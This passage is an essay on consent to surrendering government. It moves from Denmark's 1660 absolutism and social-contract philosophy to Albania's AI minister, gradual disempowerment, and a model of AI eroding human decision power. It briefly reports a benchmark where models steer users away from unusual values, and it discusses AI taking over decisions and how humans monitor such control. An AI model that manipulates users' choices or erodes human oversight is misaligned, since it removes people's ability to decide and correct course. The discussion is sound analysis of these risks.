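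An assistant that refuses to choose Dana's job for her could still talk her out of what she wanted from it. Another of the benchmark's tests describes a user with an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, who must choose between it and something conventional, such as money. Models lose points if they steer the user towards the conventional option. Anthropic's models, which were the best at leaving important decisions to users, did worst on this test, averaging 25.1 percent.

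## Peoples that hand over their government, to a king or to an AI

Dana can hand over only her own decisions, but a people that hands over its government also hands over the decisions of those who voted against it, those whom nobody asked, and everyone born later. The Danes gave their king absolute power in the seventeenth century, and their descendants lived under it for almost two hundred years.

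### Denmark in 1660

Until 1660, Denmark elected its kings. Before his coronation, a new king had to sign a charter limiting his power, which he shared with a council of noblemen. Then Denmark fought two wars with Sweden that emptied its treasury. It lost its provinces east of the Sound, and the Swedes besieged Copenhagen. In September 1660, King Frederick III called the estates, which were assemblies of nobles, clergy and townsmen, to Copenhagen to discuss new taxes. The peasants, who made up most of the population, had no representatives.

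The nobles insisted on their traditional exemption from tax, which infuriated the other two estates. In early October, the clergy and townsmen proposed making the crown hereditary. This would weaken the nobles, because a king who inherits his throne doesn't have to sign a charter to get it. The council refused. The king then closed the city gates and put his troops on alert, so the nobles couldn't break up the meeting by going home. On 13 October, the estates offered him the hereditary crown, and soon afterwards cancelled his charter.

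The estates hadn't yet agreed to absolute rule. A committee tried to design a new constitution, failed, and left the matter to the king. In January 1661, his government circulated a document granting him hereditary and absolute power, and members of the estates signed it without meeting to debate it.

The King's Law of 1665 placed the king above all human laws and made him answerable only to God. He alone could make laws, appoint officials, declare war and raise taxes. He had to remain a Lutheran, keep the kingdom undivided and leave the King's Law unchanged. Any promise he made to limit his power would be void. The preamble claimed that the estates had acted of their own free will, without prompting from the king. His successors didn't publish the law until 1709, so most of the people it governed couldn't have read it before then.

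Absolutism ended in Denmark in 1848, while revolutions were spreading across Europe. Frederick VII had just inherited the throne when thousands of people marched to his palace to demand a constitution. By the time they arrived, he had already dismissed his ministers, and he signed a constitution in June 1849. The King's Law forbade him to give up his power, but the rule was useless once he was willing to do so and his subjects wanted him to.

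### Who agreed, and for whom

The clergy and townsmen have the best claim to have consented to the hereditary crown, since they proposed it. It is less clear that they consented to absolute rule. They left the constitution to the king and then signed what he sent them, months after the crisis that had brought them together.

The nobles agreed behind locked gates, under pressure the king had created himself, so he is closer to the robber than to the surgeon. But the nobles were also defending an unfair tax exemption at everyone else's expense. A ruler doesn't obviously wrong people by forcing them to give up such a privilege, though he does wrong them if he uses the same pressure to take away their say in government altogether.

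Nobody asked the peasants whether they agreed to absolute monarchy in 1660. Even the townsmen had sent their deputies only to talk about taxes, which gave the deputies no authority to hand over the government. The nobles had governed the peasants before 1660, so it isn't obvious that the change made the peasants worse off. In 1733, the absolute monarchy bound peasant men to the estates where they lived, and in 1788, it began to free them. The peasants couldn't remove the government that made both decisions.

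### What Hobbes thought a people could sign

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes would have considered the nobles' signatures binding. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that people without a common power over them would live in a war of all against all, and that fear of this gives them good reason to accept a sovereign. He also thought promises made out of fear are binding, including a defeated man's promise to obey his conqueror in exchange for his life.

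*Inalienable rights and liberal-contractarian theories of justice* (Ellerman, 2008) quotes Hobbes's agreement, in which each person says to every other, "I authorize and give up my right of governing myself", on condition that the others do the same. The subjects make this agreement with each other, and the sovereign promises them nothing, so he can't break it. A subject who accuses him of injustice is accusing himself, because the subjects have authorised whatever the sovereign does.

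Hobbes's formula combines delegation with alienation. A man whose agent acts in his name can dismiss the agent, and a man who sells his car no longer answers for how the new owner drives. Hobbes's subjects have the disadvantages of both arrangements, because the sovereign's acts count as their own and they can't dismiss him. They may still resist a sovereign who tries to kill them, and they no longer owe him obedience once he can't protect them.

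### Locke and Rousseau object

Locke's argument against absolute slavery also applies to peoples. Nobody can give away more power than he has. A man has no right to destroy his own life whenever he pleases, so he can't give a ruler that right. The argument depends on Locke's belief that our lives belong to God, and it leaves room for a king with very wide but not unlimited powers.

Locke's other argument doesn't depend on the religious premise. He thought people leave the state of nature because they need an impartial judge to settle their disputes. An absolute king can judge disputes between his subjects, but nobody can judge one between a subject and the king. Locke compared people who accept such a ruler to someone who takes care to avoid foxes but feels safe being eaten by lions. This is a direct objection to the King's Law, which made the king answerable only to God. Hobbes could reply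 that any judge above the king would be the real sovereign, but courts and parliaments can check each other without any of them having the last word on everything.

Rousseau argued that even if a man could give himself away, he couldn't give away his children, who are born free. An arbitrary government would therefore be legitimate only if each generation were free to accept or reject it, and then it would no longer be arbitrary. He also asked where a majority gets its right to decide for everyone else. People have to agree to majority voting itself, so he thought they must have been unanimous at least once.

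### Lending power and giving it away

The Danish law shares its Latin name, *Lex Regia*, with a Roman law by which, according to the jurist Ulpian, the Roman people had handed all their power to the emperor. Medieval lawyers disagreed about whether this was a *translatio*, a permanent transfer, or a *concessio*, a grant of the use of power that the people could take back.

Ellerman thinks the distinction between giving up authority and delegating it mattered more to the history of democracy than the one between consent and force, because defenders of absolute rule also appealed to consent. Thomas Aquinas held that a people gives up its authority when it sets up a ruler. Marsilius of Padua and Bartolus of Saxoferrato, two Italian writers of the fourteenth century, held that it only delegates its authority, so a ruler is an official whom the people can dismiss. Grotius held that a people can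 give up its authority, and cited the Campanians, who surrendered their city, lands and temples to Rome. But by his own account necessity had forced them to do this, so they are a poor example of a people choosing freely.

Ellerman is right that consent by itself doesn't make a government democratic. But calling a grant of power a loan doesn't mean the people can take it back. Frederick III had called the estates because he needed their agreement to raise money. Once he could tax without them, neither he nor his successors had much reason to call them again, and Denmark had no representative assemblies until the 1830s, when the king allowed some that could only advise him. A people that lends its government to a ruler needs to keep control of something the ruler depends on, such as the power to refuse taxes.

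### Nozick's ten thousand masters

In "The Tale of the Slave", from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asks you to imagine being a slave whose situation improves in stages. At first a brutal master beats you whenever he likes. He becomes kinder and later asks for only three days' work a week. Then he lets you take a job in the city if you send him three-sevenths of your wages and obey his rules about dangerous activities.

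Next, the master lets his 10,000 other slaves vote on how much of your wages to take and what to forbid you to do. They let you join their discussions. Then they let you write down a vote, which they will open only if they are tied. Finally, they count your vote along with theirs, though it still makes a difference only if they are tied. Nozick asks at which point you stopped being a slave.

It is hard to name the step at which the slave stops being a slave, and that counts against the idea that a vote gives each person control of her own life. One vote in 10,001 gives her almost no control. The American anarchist Lysander Spooner similarly argued in the nineteenth century that someone who can choose a new master every few years is still a slave.

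But the tale hides a change in the relationship between the people. By the end, no master stands above the group, and the other 10,000 live under the same rules and pay the same share as you. If they vote to take all your wages, they lose theirs too. That gives you some protection, though not enough if they can pass a rule that applies only to people like you. To be safe from them, you would need rights they can't vote away and a practical chance to leave. So having a vote doesn't necessarily end mastery, but a people that can remove its rulers is much better off than the Danes of 1661.

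### The outvoted and the unborn

Unlike Ruth's paper, which binds only Ruth, a collective decision also binds people who refused. Philosophers have tried to explain this by saying that those people consented tacitly. Locke thought that anyone who lives in a country and uses its roads has tacitly agreed to obey its laws. The Scottish philosopher David Hume replied that a poor man who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day isn't free to leave. Hume compared this man to someone carried onto a ship while asleep, who doesn't accept the captain's authority just by staying on board, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

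Tacit consent also justifies too much. Ellerman describes how Samuel Seabury, an American clergyman, used it to defend slavery in 1861. Seabury imagined a reader laughing at the idea that a runaway slave had made a contract with his master, and asked whether that reader had ever signed the social contract that supposedly bound him to society. The slave had far less chance to leave than the reader did, but anyone who uses residence as proof of consent needs to say how much chance to leave is enough.

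It seems better to admit that the outvoted haven't consented, and to ask what else could justify imposing the decision on them. If a town has to build one bridge or none, somebody will be disappointed whatever it does, and a vote at least gives each person the same say. That justification is weaker when the majority votes to abolish voting. The people who lost could have hoped to win next time, and the majority takes that chance away without their agreement.

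Future generations have no vote, and the living can't avoid making decisions for them. A parent may consent to an operation for a baby, because the baby can't decide and waiting would harm it, but she may not sell the baby. Someone who consents on another person's behalf has to act in that person's interest and should, if possible, leave them able to make their own decisions later. A parliament that borrows money for a railway can meet this standard, but the Danish estates couldn't, because they gave away the means by which their grandchildren might have disagreed.

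### Albania's AI minister

No people has yet handed its government to an AI, though Albania has given one a ministerial title. The Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported on 11 September 2025 that Prime Minister Edi Rama had presented a system called Diella as the cabinet member who would oversee all public procurement. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption". According to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), he said in January 2026 that Albania is a country of cousins, whereas technology has no friends and doesn't accept coffee.

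Diella's legal status is weaker than its title suggests. *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*, by the American law firm Akin, says the appointment counts as symbolic because the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over eighteen. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the system. That September, the government had Diella's avatar argue to parliament that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). That argument doesn't address the citizenship requirement, which Diella doesn't meet.

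Its documented work is also modest. It began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. By September 2025, the Albanian Government had counted 972,000 interactions and 36,000 documents carrying its digital seal. These figures show heavy use of the assistant, but they don't show that it has decided who wins a contract.

The actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice Diella uses, sued the government in February 2026. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, reports that Bisha says she never consented to this use. According to Ta Nea, she had signed a contract for the website's assistant, but not for a minister. She wants a million euros and says that strangers now treat her as a member of the government. A court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but let Bisha's case continue. If her account is right,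 the government used her face for a much larger purpose than the one she agreed to.

ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that, by the system's first anniversary, prosecutors were investigating the agency that built it over alleged bid-rigging. The investigation doesn't prove anyone guilty or show that anyone tampered with Diella. But it exposes the gap in Rama's argument about coffee, because people who can't bribe the software may still be able to bribe those who write its rules or decide what data it receives. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reported that on 25 September 2026 he told the United Nations his government had created Diella to make services more accessible and the state more accountable, which is harder to check than a promise of clean tenders.

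Albanian voters didn't choose Diella directly, since Rama announced the AI minister four months after winning an election. But they did elect Rama, they can remove him, and his successor can switch Diella off. A politician has delegated power here, rather than a people surrendering it. The Lowy Institute's *Albania's AI-generated minister* repeats a critic's phrase, "avatar democracy", in which accountability becomes a performance. The danger is that ministers will blame the avatar for decisions that remain legally theirs.

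### Would people vote for it?

Some people say they would like an AI to govern them. In 2021, researchers at IE University in Spain asked people in eleven countries how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Fifty-one percent of European respondents and 75 percent of Chinese respondents were in favour, while 60 percent of Americans were against.

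The question combined having fewer politicians with having more AI, so someone who dislikes politicians might say yes for that reason alone. Most of the parliament would also have remained human. The survey was done before ChatGPT, so opinions may have changed in either direction.

In a more recent poll, Americans preferred human control to faster development of AI by eight to one, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration*. This points the other way, but the question was different, and someone with that preference could still want an AI to award building contracts. Neither result comes close to collective consent. Even if 51 percent actually voted to give an AI seats in parliament, they would still have to justify this to the other 49 percent.

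### Losing control without a vote

The Danes signed a document when they handed over their government. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of society without ever formally agreeing to it, and without any AI trying to seize power.

They start from the fact that governments, economies and cultures have depended on people. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, a company needs workers and customers, and a culture needs people to make things and pass them on. This dependence gives ordinary people influence even where they have no vote. As AI takes over the work, they lose that influence, and formal controls such as elections may weaken too. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies would have less reason to keep its citizens content, much as rulers with oil revenue can often ignore taxpayers. Similarly,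 Frederick III needed the estates for their money only until he could tax without them.

The losses can also reinforce each other. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to lobby for laws that favour automation, and AI-written media can make those laws popular. Anyone who refuses to automate may lose business to a competitor who automates. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent and could amount to an existential catastrophe.

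The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, complained in July 2026 that an AI experiment was under way on our societies "without a plan and without consent", according to Geo News' *UN chief says world must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future* (2026). He added that most countries had no say in the decisions. That is true, but people have given many small consents, and the question is what kind of consent these amount to together.

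### A planning committee in three years

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, to measure this kind of loss. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter when they agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them.

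They identify three ways that AI can reduce people's power. It can replace people who used to decide, join the group that decides, or control which options reach that group. Suppose all three happen in a town called Harby, whose planning committee has seven members and decides by majority. Any four members form a minimal decisive coalition, which makes 35 possible coalitions, all made up entirely of people.

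In the first year, two members retire. Software now handles the routine applications that took up most of their time, so the council doesn't replace them. Five members remain and any three can decide, so there are 10 minimal coalitions.

In the second year, the council discovers that the committee has approved houses on a flood plain. To prevent this from happening again, it gives one vote to an AI that assesses flood risk and another to an AI that assesses costs. The committee has seven votes again and 35 minimal coalitions, but only 5 of them consist entirely of people. The two AIs can win with the support of any two of the five people.

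In the third year, developers submit sixty plans for the old railway yard. Nobody has time to read them all, so another AI picks the best three. Committee members may ask to see the rest, and for a few months they do. The number of votes hasn't changed, but the committee now chooses among three plans instead of sixty.

Each of these decisions was reasonable and had majority support, but all five members might have refused the whole arrangement if someone had proposed it at the start. Giving the AIs votes seemed safe while people chose what to vote on, and letting an AI choose the shortlist seemed safe to members who were thinking of their own votes. The changes are riskier together than separately, so agreeing to each one isn't the same as agreeing to the combination.

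Albania may soon try something similar. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* describes a plan to give 83 members of parliament their own AI assistants by the end of 2026. The assistants would brief members on sessions they had missed and suggest responses in debates. The assistants wouldn't vote, but a member who relied on a briefing would see only what the assistant had included.

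Moon and Boudreaux define an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. Harby is far from that state, but Denmark was already in it after 1661, because the king formed a coalition of one. The number of coalitions therefore measures how concentrated power is, but we have to look at their members to see whether AI is involved.

Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) suggests simpler warning signs, such as how often people override an AI's recommendation and how long they have to decide. But an override rate is easy to misread. If Harby's members never ask for a fourth plan, the shortlist may be excellent, or the members may have stopped checking. The town could find out by having someone read twenty of the rejected plans each year.

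### Objections

One objection is that nobody ever consents to the combined effect of many separate choices. Millions of people bought cars, but no electorate voted for cars to reshape its cities. If such a change is illegitimate whenever nobody agreed to the overall result, then so is most of modern life. This objection seems right, so the missing consent can't be the whole complaint about Harby. The difference would have to be that people could still vote to close a street to traffic, whereas gradual disempowerment could remove their ability to change course.

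Some people expect AI to strengthen that ability. If everyone had a capable assistant that really worked for them, it could warn them about the trend and negotiate with other people's assistants to stop it. But *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* raises the question of whether collective action problems get easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together. Cleverer diplomats might end an arms race, or they might find new ways to threaten each other. We don't know, and the answer matters a good deal to how worried we should be.

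*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* accepts the model that Kulveit and colleagues built but disputes the conditions it starts from. How much control most people have now is a fair question. A Danish peasant in 1659 had little power to lose, and the same may be true of someone living under a dictatorship today. But people with little influence still have reason to object to a change that would make it harder to gain any.

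The hardest objection is that an AI might govern better. If Harby's AIs choose safer and cheaper houses, residents gain something real, and it would be strange to give that up so that five people can feel in charge. I suspect many residents would accept the trade, and they needn't be foolish to do so. They should still want a way to find out if the AIs get worse, and people able to take over if that happens.

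### What the European Commission's advisers ask for

On 16 November 2026, the European Commission's scientific advisers and its ethics group published a non-binding joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They say that lower-risk uses of AI may go ahead faster, but that high-risk, highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse deployments need stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that make them, and regulation to protect human agency and democratic accountability throughout.

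It is sensible to be more cautious about changes that are hard to reverse, and the Danish estates should have considered this. But Harby could have reversed any one of its three changes in an afternoon. A regulator who examined them one at a time might have approved them all, and the town could still have ended up with nobody able to do the committee's old job. The advisers also call for continuous monitoring, which could detect this problem if the monitors look at whole institutions as well as single systems. More specifically, Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations keep the expertise needed to restore human decision-making and test whether they could restore it.

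"Human oversight" can also mean very little. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) imagines a housing clerk who oversees a tool that ranks applicants. She may move any name on the list, but she has forty minutes for two hundred names, or twelve seconds each, and she can't see what the ranking left out. The applicants can't question the ranking at all. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* sets a more useful standard by requiring that decisions made with AI stay under identifiable human authority and be transparent enough for people to contest. To meet it, the housing office would have to tell a rejected applicant why she came 140th and send her appeal to someone with the time to read it and the power to move her up.
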